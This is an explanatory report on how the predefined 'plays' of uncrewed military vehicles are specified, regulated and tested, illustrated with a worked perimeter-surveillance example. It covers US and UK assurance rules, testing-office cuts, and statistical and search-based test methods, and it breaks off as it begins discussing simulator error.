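# Assuring that the predefined behaviors of uncrewed vehicles execute predictably

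## What is a play, and when does it execute predictably?

Uncrewed vehicles are aircraft, ground vehicles, ships and submarines that operate with nobody on board. Military operators have mostly controlled them one at a time, often with several people per vehicle, an arrangement that does not scale to teams of vehicles. One answer is to command them by play. A play is a predefined behavior, stored in a library, that an operator calls by name with a few parameters. One or more vehicles then carry it out on their own. For example, "Watch this perimeter" is a play whose parameters would include the perimeter's location.

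An operator who calls a play gives up control over the details, so a force that uses plays needs grounds for believing the vehicles will behave as expected. Engineers provide those grounds by testing and simulating plays, proving properties of them mathematically, and adding monitors that intervene during operation. Good evidence is hardest to get when operators combine plays that engineers checked separately, and when a play adapts to its circumstances through rules, replanning or learning. Most of the public evidence comes from US defense and aerospace work.

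### From the football field to the control station

The idea of a play comes from team sports. A quarterback calls a play, which sets a goal and an acceptable range of behavior for each player, and the players work out the rest in response to the defense. *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) describes how to apply this to aircraft. The work was part of a program at DARPA, the US defense research agency, that wanted one person to control five or more uncrewed combat aircraft in a realistic simulation. The uncrewed aircraft then flying over Afghanistan reportedly took four or five controllers each. In the aircraft version of a play, a pilot might tell an uncrewed wingman to "Reconnoiter". The pilot has to name the area, and the software picks the path and speed.

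This definition leaves a lot of freedom. Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, uses the example of the Hail Mary pass, in which receivers run far downfield and the quarterback throws long to one of them. The receivers can run and dodge in countless ways, and the play is still recognizably a Hail Mary. But the definition excludes a running play, even one that gains just as much ground. Judging a play therefore means asking both whether the team reached the goal and whether it used a method the definition allows.

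Live trials followed. *HyCIRCA* (Goldman, Bryce and colleagues, 2018) describes flight experiments in which operators working with Marine training forces called plays such as "surveil-area" for teams of up to six military aircraft, and the software replanned in under a second when goals changed. Slides from NASA cover two flight demonstrations in California, in 2009 and 2011, that mixed real and simulated vehicles. They also report that, in a simulator, operators who called plays reacted faster, were more accurate and had a lower workload than those who used scripts or manual tools. In *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (Draper, Calhoun and colleagues, 2017), a single operator managed a dozen simulated vehicles defending a base. The simulator results are good evidence that plays make the operator's job easier, but they do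 not show whether the vehicles always stay within what the play permits.

That second matter has become more pressing as the approach moves into procurement. The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed aircraft that will fly alongside crewed fighters, using software that carries out complex actions from a pilot's basic directions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*. In June, Edwards Air Force Base (2026) announced contracts to develop and produce the first generation, along with a competitive market in mission software from six vendors. Two vendors may well implement the same command differently, and if they do, evidence about one version does not carry over to the other.

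The word "play" is used for behaviors of different complexity. *Mission-Based Architecture for Swarm Composability* (Giles, 2018), a dissertation on aircraft swarms, divides missions into phases, phases into tactics, tactics into plays and plays into algorithms. Its plays are small maneuvers such as Launch, Split, Join and Orbit, while "watch this perimeter" would be closer to a tactic. The difference matters when someone claims to have verified a play, because verifying Orbit is a much smaller achievement than verifying a behavior that also decides which aircraft should orbit and where.

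### What happens beneath one call

Suppose an operator at an air base tells three small aircraft to watch a 12-kilometer perimeter fence. Software for such commands exists. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Project for multi-UAV cooperative decision making* (a UAV is an unmanned aerial vehicle) is an open-source system of about 30 services that exchange messages, one of which builds flight patterns for filming perimeters, roads and coasts. In *Automated UAV Tasks for Search and Surveillance*, Kingston, Rasmussen and Humphrey explain how the perimeter pattern works.

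The top layer is the play. The operator draws the fence line and the zones that the aircraft must stay inside or avoid, and can set the camera's view angle and the image resolution in meters of ground per pixel. In the design by Miller and colleagues, a planner then either completes the plan within these instructions or reports why it cannot.

The software next allocates the tasks. Kingston and colleagues write the open choices as a formula, in which *a* + *b* means "do one or the other", *a* · *b* means "assign *a*, then *b*" and *a* ‖ *b* means "assign both, in any order". If the software cuts the fence into three stretches and any of the three aircraft may take any stretch, there are 3³ = 27 ways to hand them out, not counting choices of camera angle or the order of work. The software searches this tree for a plan that respects the zones, and tries to minimize the longest distance flown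 by any one aircraft. After it finds a first solution, it searches only to a limited depth, so the plan is good but not necessarily the best.

Route planning turns each stretch of fence into waypoints. An aircraft with speed *V* and maximum turn rate *u* has a minimum turning radius of *r* = *V*/*u*. At 25 meters per second and 0.1 radians per second, that radius is 250 meters, which is too wide to follow the sharp corners of a fence. The planner therefore smooths the line by repeatedly dropping the point whose removal changes the shape least, then lays a flight path alongside the simplified line. During the flight, the camera swings so that the share of the fence it has filmed keeps pace with the share of the path flown.

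At the lowest level of control, the autopilot flies from waypoint to waypoint. A smoothed path through these waypoints is only approximately flyable, and the aircraft may deviate from it. Miller and colleagues add an event handler above the autopilot to adjust the plan from moment to moment.

| Layer | What the operator fixes | What the software decides |
|---|---|---|
| Play | The fence line, the zones, the picture detail | Whether the call is feasible |
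| Task allocation | Which aircraft are eligible, if the operator cares | Which aircraft takes which stretch |
| Route planning | The view angle, if the operator cares | Waypoints and camera pointing |
| Autopilot | Nothing, once the play is running | Bank, throttle and the path actually flown |

### Three meanings of "predictable"

People who ask for a predictable play may want any of three properties, and a play can have one without the others. Let *p* stand for the parameters of the call, and *x* for the conditions in which the vehicles carry out the play, such as wind, fuel and starting positions. Each run produces a flight history *h*. The play is repeatable if the same *p* and *x* always give the same *h*. It is bounded if *h* stays inside stated limits for every *x* in a stated range. It is foreseeable if the operator, who knows *p* but only some of *x*, can tell beforehand roughly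 what *h* will be.

A play can be repeatable without being bounded. Suppose the planner places a leg 40 meters from a keep-out zone, and a steady crosswind pushes the aircraft 60 meters off the planned path toward the zone at the turn. In that wind, the aircraft enters the zone on every run because the planner applied the restriction to the planned path, but the autopilot flew a different one.

Conversely, a play can stay within every limit and still run differently from one time to the next. Suppose two aircraft are equally close to the northern stretch, and the software assigns it to the one whose message arrives first. Tiny differences in timing between the software's own services then determine which aircraft goes. With the same call and the same conditions, aircraft 1 may fly north on Monday and aircraft 2 on Tuesday, both well inside every limit. An operator might even want some of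 this variation, because an intruder who has timed a perfectly regular patrol knows when the gap comes.

An operator can fail to foresee what a play will do even when nothing else has gone wrong. Suppose the operator asks for the northern stretch to be filmed and then the southern one. The software assigns them in that order to two different aircraft, but the aircraft assigned to the southern stretch is nearer and finishes first. Kingston and colleagues warn of this difference between the order of assignment and the order of execution. The software has followed its rules and would do the same again from the same positions, but the operator sees the southern stretch filmed first and may reasonably suspect a fault.

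Many surprises come from things left unstated in the call. Miller observes that a captain doesn't have to tell the team not to shoot the opposing players, because everyone shares a background of rules and priorities. Uncrewed vehicles have only a limited version of this background, such as a default to fly to a set point after losing the control signal, or an alert when fuel falls to the level needed to get home. An aircraft on the fence that loses its radio link in the fortieth minute will leave, and whether the other two close the gap depends on a design decision the operator may not know about. As a partial remedy, Miller proposes a warning before the play starts if it will run an aircraft down to its fuel limit. He still expects any moderately complex system to produce some unexpected results.

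A War on the Rocks commentary on autonomous wingmen treats surprise as a normal part of operating them. It calls on the Air Force to train operators for surprises and to write an "agent manual" that rates how hard each task is for the machine and estimates the probability of the risk. This is weaker than predicting what the vehicle will do, because the operator would know only the odds, and those would be only as reliable as the trials used to estimate them.

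### What the maker of a play can promise

Because the vehicle is free to choose how it carries out a play, no one can promise the exact path it will take. Miller and colleagues note that the only practical examples of completely specified missions are records of missions already flown. They describe a plan that sets the flaps to 3.17 degrees at a time given to the hundredth of a second. Such a plan would be out of date long before takeoff, because the need for that setting arises only a fraction of a second ahead.

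For the fence, the maker might promise a limit, that no aircraft leaves its permitted zone, and an outcome, that a camera passes every point at least every ten minutes. Different methods would achieve that outcome. Three evenly spaced aircraft circling the fence at 25 meters per second pass any given point every 160 seconds. If each instead flies back and forth along its own 4-kilometer stretch, the ends of each stretch go unwatched for up to 320 seconds, plus the time for a turn. If only one aircraft remains, it can still keep the promise by circling the whole fence every 480 seconds, but not by flying back and forth along the full length, which would leave the ends unwatched for at least 960 seconds. So a promise about outcomes means little without the conditions under which it holds, and those conditions depend on the method the play uses.

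Sometimes the outcome will also be impossible to achieve. Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, distinguishes several ways of instructing a subordinate. A subordinate given a goal must achieve it by any available means, and one given a plan must follow it whatever the outcome, but either may instead report being unable to. This duty to report makes it realistic to promise an outcome. Nobody can guarantee a view of the fence in a storm, but a designer can promise that the operator will be told promptly when coverage lapses. The specification must also state whether the call is a goal or a plan. Otherwise testers cannot tell whether an aircraft that leaves its route to keep the fence in view has passed or failed.

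### Verification, validation and the operating envelope

Verification means showing that a system meets its specification, which for the fence means showing that the ten-minute promise holds. Validation means showing that the specification fits the real need, or that a model fits the real world. If an intruder can cut through the fence and vanish in four minutes, the play will be no use to the base even if engineers have completely verified the ten-minute promise.

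Models need validating too. Kingston and colleagues compute where the camera points by assuming flat ground and a level aircraft, though they say more elaborate models would fit into the same framework. On flat ground, a camera at height *H* pointing at angle *θ* below the horizontal is aimed at a spot *H*/tan *θ* away horizontally. At a height of 300 meters and an angle of 45 degrees, that distance is 300 meters, so the planner flies the aircraft 300 meters to one side of the fence. If the ground there is actually 50 meters higher than modeled, the center of the picture falls only 250 meters away. With a narrow field of view of 5 degrees, the far edge of the picture reaches 250/tan 42.5°, or about 273 meters, so the fence never appears, even though every check against the flat-ground model would pass.

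The operating envelope is the range of conditions in which someone has shown that a play works. For this play it would cover at least wind, terrain, radio coverage and the number of aircraft still flying. Anyone who claims that the play is predictable has to state the envelope and which of the three meanings of "predictable" they are using.

Four kinds of evidence can support such a claim. Tests run the play, in simulation or in the field, under a sample of conditions from the envelope. Proofs can cover every case, but only for a mathematical model of the play. Runtime monitors check the vehicle during operation and switch to a simpler controller when it nears a limit. They can support a claim that the vehicle will stay within its limits, but they do not predict its path. Records of use show how the play behaved in conditions that testers did not choose.

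## What must be shown before a play is fielded, and who judges it?

US rules have no category for plays. The requirements for a play such as "watch this perimeter" are spread over three Department of Defense documents and depend on whether the aircraft carry weapons, who picks the targets, and whether the software learned its behavior from data. Two of the documents bind the department: *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), and *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The third, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), is advisory (its introduction reads "this guidebook is not a directive").

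In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The 90 days ended on September 3, but no revised text appears to be public, so the January 2023 version is still the one to read.

### Which plays fall under the weapons directive

An autonomous weapon system, in the directive, is one that can select and engage targets after activation with no further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous one engages only targets that an operator has selected. The directive covers both kinds but leaves out unarmed platforms, mines, cyber capabilities and anything that is not a weapon system. Some of the weapons it covers also need the approval of three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. Small changes to the perimeter play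 move it from one group to another:

| Version of the perimeter play | Under the directive? | Senior approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carry only cameras | No | No |
| Armed aircraft; an operator selects each target | Yes | No |
| Armed aircraft that, under supervision, select and shoot down drones in a mass attack on the base | Yes | No |
| Armed aircraft that select and fire on intruders on foot | Yes | Yes, twice |

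The drone-defense version does not need senior approval because an exception covers supervised weapons that engage only equipment and protect occupied bases from sudden or massed attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the approvals in urgent cases.

Whether a system needs senior approval can depend as much on how it is operated as on how it is engineered. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole attack alone, though the military has run them with an operator making the final decision. The same software could therefore need two senior approvals or none. What the directive covers may also change with the update. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets is itself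 a weapon system. On that view, some plays flown by unarmed aircraft would come under the directive.

### What the directive demands

Every weapon under the directive, including those exempt from senior approval, must go through verification and validation of its hardware and software, and then realistic testing. The results must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as anticipated against an enemy who adapts, and that it will keep its engagements within the time and area the commander intended or, if it cannot, stop or ask the operator. The weapon must also be robust enough to keep failures few and their consequences small.

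The directive gives no figure for how much confidence is sufficient. Its glossary defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission, since a weapon that never fired would have the lowest risk. One of the department's under secretaries is responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but the directive contains none, so two honest reviewers could disagree about whether the same test report passes.

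The provisions on changes cover a system's "operating states" and the table of permitted transitions between them. The director of operational testing can order extra tests for each new or revised state, and a change to the table may require a fresh operational test of the whole system. If testers count each running play as a state, a library of ten plays allows 10 × 9 = 90 direct switches from one play to another, and an eleventh play adds 20 more. The director could then ask for a great deal of retesting from a program that issues new plays every few months.

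Before fielding a weapon that needs senior approval, the three officials must confirm that testers have assessed its performance under realistic conditions, including enemy action, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. The office of the director of operational testing evaluates whether the weapons on its oversight list have met the test standards. It also has a seat on the working group that supports the three officials, but the director has no vote.

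### Developmental and operational testing

Developmental testing checks whether the system meets its specification, and looks for faults while there is still time to fix them. The contractor does much of it, alongside government test teams that work with the program. Operational testing checks whether ordinary users can do their jobs with the system in realistic conditions. Each service has an operational test agency, separate from the program office, that runs these tests. The Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees the agencies' work on selected programs.

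In a developmental test at the air base, testers might fly one aircraft along a marked line in measured crosswinds and compare its track with the plan. In an operational test, the base's own guards would work the console for a week of nights while another team jammed the radio and tried to get through the fence. The play could pass the first test and still fail the second because a tired guard overlooked an alert.

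For both armed and unarmed systems, the manual requires operational testers to keep a set of test data that the developer never sees. This set must share no examples with the training data and must include conditions unlike those in training. This stops the developer from tuning the software to the test, deliberately or not. Testers must also evaluate how well the user can predict and interpret the system's actions across the operating envelope, including when the system leaves it. That is close to foreseeability, and it requires measurements on people as well as on aircraft.

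The manual leaves a large gap because it does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, or to generative AI. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which software learns from labeled examples, as the area with the most mature test procedures. It therefore covers a camera system that learned to recognize people from labeled pictures, but not a policy that learned in simulation how to chase an intruder, although the policy's behavior is probably harder to predict. The department intends to extend the manual when procedures mature. The December 2024 text appears to be the current one.

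The guidebook is broader because it covers machines that act on complex programmed rules as well as those that learn. The first difficulty it lists is that requirements are often too broad, too narrow, inconsistent or impossible to test. According to the guidebook, when no human is at the controls, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester. It recommends methods including formal verification, runtime assurance and task-by-task certification, but program managers are not required to follow it.

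Testers report what they find, and other people accept the risk that remains. The directive refers designers to Military Standard 882E, under which engineers grade each hazard by its severity and probability. Under department policy, the service's acquisition executive accepts a high risk, a program executive officer accepts a serious one, and the program manager accepts anything lower. A user representative must concur for the two upper grades. So for most hazards, the program manager accepts the risk and is also responsible for delivering the system on time.

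### An assurance case for the fence

Evidence about a play comes from a calculation, a proof about a model, some flights, and a few nights with the guards. An assurance case is a structured argument that leads from these separate pieces of evidence to a claim about the system and states its assumptions. The guidebook lists assurance cases among its recommended practices.

For the perimeter play, the claim at the top might read as follows. In steady wind of up to 10 meters per second, with at least one aircraft flying and a terrain map accurate to 10 meters, a camera passes every point of the fence at least every ten minutes, or the operator receives an alert within 30 seconds of a lapse. In the same conditions, no aircraft leaves its permitted zone. Four smaller claims would support it:

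| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| One aircraft can circle the fence in under ten minutes | A lap-time calculation, checked in flight | Wind stays within the limit |
| The camera stays on the fence | A ground survey and footage from test flights | Nobody has moved the fence or the soil since |
| The operator hears of a lapse within 30 seconds | Trials in which testers cover a camera or cut a radio link | Real failures resemble the ones testers chose |
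| Aircraft stay in their zone | Measured drift in crosswinds, plus a monitor that turns them back | The software in service is the version that flew the tests |

The first row shows where the wind limit comes from. Take the 12-kilometer fence as a square, 3 kilometers on each side, and an aircraft that flies at 25 meters per second through the air. In still air, a lap takes 480 seconds. Now let a steady wind of *w* meters per second blow along two of the sides. The aircraft flies one side against the wind, one with it, and two across it, where it must point partly into the wind to hold its line. Leaving aside the corners, the lap time in seconds is

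*T* = 3000/(25 − *w*) + 3000/(25 + *w*) + 6000/√(625 − *w*²).

At 10 meters per second, *T* is about 548 seconds, and the promise holds with 52 seconds to spare. At 13 meters per second, *T* is about 610 seconds, and a lone aircraft can no longer keep the promise. Someone who knew only the still-air figure would have assumed a margin of two minutes.

Writing out the argument like this lets an outsider challenge it. A reviewer could object that real wind comes in gusts, or that covering a camera lens is a much cleaner failure than a camera freezing on an old picture. The number of flights and trials needed to answer such objections depends on how much of the envelope those tests cover, which is a hard problem in itself. A neat diagram can also hide a weak case. The people who write the case usually want it approved, and it is easier to collect support for a claim than to look for evidence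 that would refute it. Much therefore depends on who reviews the case and how free they are to reject it.

### Whether practice matches the guidance

Written guidance has improved quickly. In a 2023 study of how the US Air Force tests AI, the National Academies was still urging the service to appoint a senior champion for the work. The manual and the guidebook both came later, but over the same period the Pentagon cut the office best placed to enforce them.

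Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the reduction in May 2025. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported that DOT&E would keep 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) put the earlier workforce at 94 employees. An August letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) describes a steeper cut, from 126 civilian posts to 30, citing the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. The letter's starting figure counts authorized posts rather than employees.

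The list of programs under oversight also shrank, from 265 to 173 according to the letter. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) instead gives 173 as the number before the office removed 90. The letter's version is more likely right, since 265 less 90 is 175, close to 173, and GAO describes a reduced capacity to oversee 173 programs. Some programs came off the list because they were cancelled or merged, and others because of a decision that they no longer needed oversight. The number of programs per authorized civilian, a crude measure of workload, rose from about two to nearly six.

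DOT&E's coverage is thinnest in the "middle tier" of acquisition, a fast track that skips some of the usual steps and where new uncrewed systems are likely to appear. In fiscal 2024 DOT&E received $10.6 million specifically to oversee more of these efforts, but by February 2026 its list included only 15 of roughly 110 active ones, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The directive's testing duties still apply to any autonomous weapons among the other 95 or so, but DOT&E is not checking that the services fulfill them. Breaking Defense also reports gaps in expertise, including in electronic warfare, which an evaluator must understand to judge how jamming would affect a team of aircraft.

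These figures measure the capacity to find faults, not the number of faults that reached the field. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says the office continued to ensure adequate testing and evaluate systems independently. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the source of most of the figures, examined the office's reorganization, so it cannot show whether the change made any particular weapon worse. Former officials told Defense One that the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. That is plausible for conventional aircraft, which the services have decades of experience testing, but less reassuring for software that decides which aircraft goes where, because the services are still learning how to test it.

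Outsiders have little chance of checking compliance. As of 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, no weapon had been required to undergo the senior review, according to Breaking Defense. In 2023, a Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department could not comment on the review of any particular system (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*). Legislative text in AGORA, *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, would require notice of waivers, which would at least show how often the department waives the review.

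### The argument over speed

Hegseth said he made the cuts to save money and time. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025) reports that they were expected to save $300 million a year, and that an internal review found redundant functions were slowing the delivery of weapons to troops. According to the White House memorandum, competitors are already deploying autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight. If that is right, delay also causes casualties among troops who face such systems without an equivalent.

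Another reason to move quickly with plays is that it improves the evidence. Software changes often, so a thorough report on version 3 is weak evidence about version 5, and a year-long test process may end up evaluating a play that is no longer in use. Fielding a limited version early, on a quiet stretch of fence with guards still on patrol, also produces records of use that no test range can supply.

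Senator Ruben Gallego made the opposing case a week after the presidential memorandum. Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that compressing testing in a rushed update risks friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that a single incident could lead an ally to withdraw access to its bases or airspace. That gives an enemy a reason to cause an incident deliberately, by manipulating a system that the Pentagon fielded hastily. This last point is the most relevant to predictability. Early use on a quiet fence shows how weather and foxes affect a play, but an opponent who has found a weakness may wait to exploit it until the stakes are higher. Only testers whose job is to act like that opponent are likely to find the weakness first.

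The memorandum calls for removing unnecessary barriers to deployment, but also for rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification. Its definition of robustness includes maintaining performance outside the intended operating conditions, which is more than most assurance cases claim. Some of the conflict between speed and testing is avoidable. Running a play against withheld data takes no longer than running it against the developer's own data. Most of the delay comes from leaving independent testers until the end. A separate GAO review recommended including them in acquisition strategies, testing in repeated rounds and gathering users' views throughout. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of its 13 recommendations, partly with five and not at all with one. However, early involvement requires staff, and an office with six programs per civilian has few available.

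### How the British arrangement differs

The United Kingdom published its own rules, *JSP 936: Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. Part 1, a directive that binds the Ministry of Defence, applies to AI across defense whether or not a weapon is involved, so it would cover a camera-only perimeter play that uses AI. Each major defense organization must name a senior officer responsible for its use of AI.

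The assurance case is also more central to British practice. Defence Standard 00-56 has long called for a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety, and military aviation rules require one for every air system. A "duty holder" in the chain of command that operates the aircraft accepts the risk to life and is personally accountable for that decision. In the American system, acquisition officials accept the risk, and users concur on the more serious risks.

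A required safety case can still be a poor one. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Its safety case had been finished the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people who prepared the case missed the danger because they assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. The independent adviser responsible for catching such errors had signed off on the case.

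## How much can simulation and live tests show?

A play may face far more conditions than anyone can test. The Department of Defense guidebook estimates that an autonomous system could encounter billions to trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, background clutter, enemy action and teammates. The perimeter play reaches that scale with 20 factors, such as wind speed, sun angle, radio quality and the number of aircraft still flying, even if each has only four levels. That gives 4²⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. Simulating one per second would take about 35,000 years.

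Coverage is how much of the operating envelope a set of tests has sampled. It differs from code coverage, which is the share of a program that runs during a test. Testers could run every line of the perimeter software on one calm afternoon and still not know how the play behaves on a windy night. Jordan and Sparrow (2025), in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, a presentation of the Pentagon's companion guidebook on AI, say that comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI-enabled systems. Testers have to choose a sample of conditions, and the value of the evidence depends on how they choose that sample.

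### What a run of clean tests proves

Suppose testers run the play *n* times under conditions drawn at random from those it will meet in service, and it never fails. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

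Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. For very few tests, 3/*n* is too high, so the table uses the exact formula.

| Clean trials | Failure rate could still be as high as | Time needed at one trial a night |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 percent | 10 nights |
| 30 | 9.5 percent | 1 month |
| 300 | 1 percent | 10 months |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent | More than 8 years |

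A behavior that fails one time in four can still pass ten demonstrations in a row. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and one failure among them raises the upper bound on the rate to about 1.6 in 1,000. If programmers then fix the fault, strictly speaking, the count starts again from zero.

The trials must also be independent. A simulator with no random element gives the same result every time it runs on the same inputs, so 3,000 such runs count as one trial. Live flights can have a milder form of this problem. Thirty flights over one field in one fortnight share much of their weather, so they count as fewer than 30 independent trials.

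Trials run in the wrong conditions are even weaker evidence. Suppose testers complete 3,000 clean trials, all in steady wind, and conclude that the play fails less than once in 1,000 nights. At the base, one night in ten is gusty, and on gusty nights the play fails one time in 50. Gusts alone then cause a failure every 500 nights on average, which is twice the rate the testers thought they had ruled out, and no number of trials in steady wind would reveal this.

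The bound also does not cover an opponent who waits for a weakness to exploit, because it describes conditions that arise by chance. Against such an opponent, the failure rate in the worst conditions they can find or create matters more than the average failure rate.

### Choosing which conditions to test

A common habit is to start from a standard case and change one factor at a time. The lap times worked out earlier for the 12-kilometer fence show how this can go wrong. The promised limit is 600 seconds, and with the aircraft evenly spaced in time, the longest gaps would be:

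| Aircraft flying | Still air | Steady wind of 13 meters per second |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 160 seconds | 203 seconds |
| One | 480 seconds | 610 seconds |

Testers who change one condition at a time see the play pass with three aircraft in still air, three in wind, and one in still air. It fails only with one aircraft in wind. The wind adds 43 seconds with three aircraft but 130 seconds with one, an effect statisticians call an interaction.

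Designed experiments change several factors at once, in a pattern that lets testers separate their effects. With three factors at two levels each, eight flights cover all the combinations. Each factor is at its low level in four flights and its high level in the other four, so testers can use the same eight flights to estimate all three effects. Changing one factor at a time would take 16 flights to estimate them as precisely, and would miss interactions between the factors. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, department regulations require statistical methods of this kind. The guidebook also recommends testing in sequence, so that each round of results helps testers decide what to fly next.

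Testing every combination of levels soon takes too many tests, and a covering array is one way to reduce the number. A covering array is a list of tests in which every pair of levels from different factors appears together at least once. The 20 factors form 190 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of levels, so there are 3,040 combinations to cover. Since each test covers 190 of them, a well-chosen list of about 30 tests is enough. Such a list would include the combination that failed in the table if "one aircraft" and "13 meters per second" were among the levels.

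Running 30 tests instead of 1.1 trillion assumes that two conditions are enough to cause a failure. Any three factors have 64 combinations of levels, and 30 tests can cover at most 30 of them. If a failure needs one aircraft, high wind and a weak radio link together, the tests may well miss it. Covering every triple takes at least 64 tests. The choice of levels matters too. If the wind levels were 0, 4, 8 and 12 meters per second, this play would pass every test in even a perfect array, because a lone aircraft starts to break the promise only between 12 and 13.

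### Searching for the edge of failure

Automated search tries to find such edges when testers don't know in advance where they are. *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) describes one tool for this, the Range Adversarial Planning Tool from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL). It looks for performance boundaries, where a small change in conditions causes a large change in the result, such as from success to failure. Live tests are expensive, and testers learn little from a scenario that the vehicle is certain to pass or fail.

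The tester lists the conditions to vary and the scores that matter, and the tool simulates a first batch of scenarios. The tool fits a statistical model to the results to predict the score at untested points and how uncertain each prediction is. It then runs new scenarios where the predicted score changes steeply and the uncertainty is high. It uses both criteria because steepness alone would keep returning it to edges it had already found, and uncertainty alone would spread the tests evenly. After many rounds, it groups the results by outcome and picks out pairs of neighboring scenarios that ended differently. Test planners can then choose scenarios from these pairs to run on the range.

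The APL team tried the tool on a simulated undersea vehicle that had to reach a goal and return before its battery ran out. Three square obstacles, each 400 meters on a side, could lie anywhere in a 2-kilometer area, so there were six numbers to vary. To measure how well the search worked, however, the team used mathematical functions with two or three inputs, because it needed problems with known boundaries. On a two-input function with sharp edges, the search covered nearly the whole boundary with less than half as many samples as a standard method that spreads tests evenly.

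Adding a third input greatly increased the number of samples needed. The team also compared two methods of identifying boundary points among 15,000 evenly spread samples of the three-input function. One found 89 percent of them, but 16 percent of its picks were wrong. The other made no wrong picks but found only 61 percent. These results are respectable, but the problems were small, and three inputs is far fewer than 20. Mullins and colleagues acknowledge that the search is still subject to exponential growth in cases. The tool has nevertheless reached working test ranges. APL installed it at the Naval Undersea Warfare Center in Keyport, and the dissertation *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* describes its use at naval facilities to find environmental triggers for safety faults in undersea vehicles.

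Chance makes the search harder because the same scenario can end differently from one run to the next. Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019), in *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, added shifting currents and navigation drift to the simulation, then ran 40,000 scenarios ten times each. In one scenario, the vehicle succeeded completely on the first run, missed part of its mission on the second, and completed the mission but broke a safety rule on the third. The planning software did not account for error in the vehicle's estimate of its position, so a vehicle following a path that was safe on the map could enter a forbidden area.

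As drift grew, the boundaries widened from lines into broad bands, until the tool labeled every scenario as a boundary and the search was no longer useful. The team then grouped scenarios by measured distances, such as how close the vehicle came to its waypoint, instead of by pass or fail. The new boundaries did not move even when drift made the vehicle miss its target every time, because the software still made the same decisions about when to turn back. This let the testers distinguish poor navigation from poor decisions, which need different repairs. For the perimeter play, this suggests recording how far each aircraft stayed from its zone limit on every run, and repeating important scenarios.

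Adaptive stress testing asks a slightly different question: what is the most likely way for the system to fail? Engineers first used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. A search program controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as gusts and sensor errors, and chooses them step by step. Among all sequences *x*₁, …, *x*_T that end in failure, it looks for the one with the largest value of

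log *p*(*x*₁) + log *p*(*x*₂) + … + log *p*(*x*_T),

where *p* is the probability of each disturbance, given what came before. Suppose one freak gust, with a probability of 1 in a million, would push an aircraft out of its zone. Three moderate gusts in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 20, would do the same. The sequence of moderate gusts has a probability of 1 in 8,000, so it is the more useful one to report. But the ranking is only as good as the probabilities that engineers gave the search program.

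Neither kind of search measures a failure rate directly. If a search finds 40 failures in 1,000 runs, the play does not necessarily fail 4 percent of the time, because the search favors scenarios likely to cause failures. If it finds none, the 3/*n* bound doesn't apply either, since the runs were not a random sample from service. Testers can correct for this by weighting each run. For example, if the search chose a scenario 50 times as often as it would occur in service, each run of it counts as one-fiftieth of a run. This requires knowing how often the scenario would occur in service, which for an intruder's tactics is mostly guesswork.

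### When the simulator is wrong

Simulation makes it practical to run many trials. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, some decision software runs only in real time, but even then 125 computers could simulate 3,000 one-hour patrols in a day. These trials measure the failure rate in the simulator, and testers need a way to estimate the real aircraft's failure rate from it.

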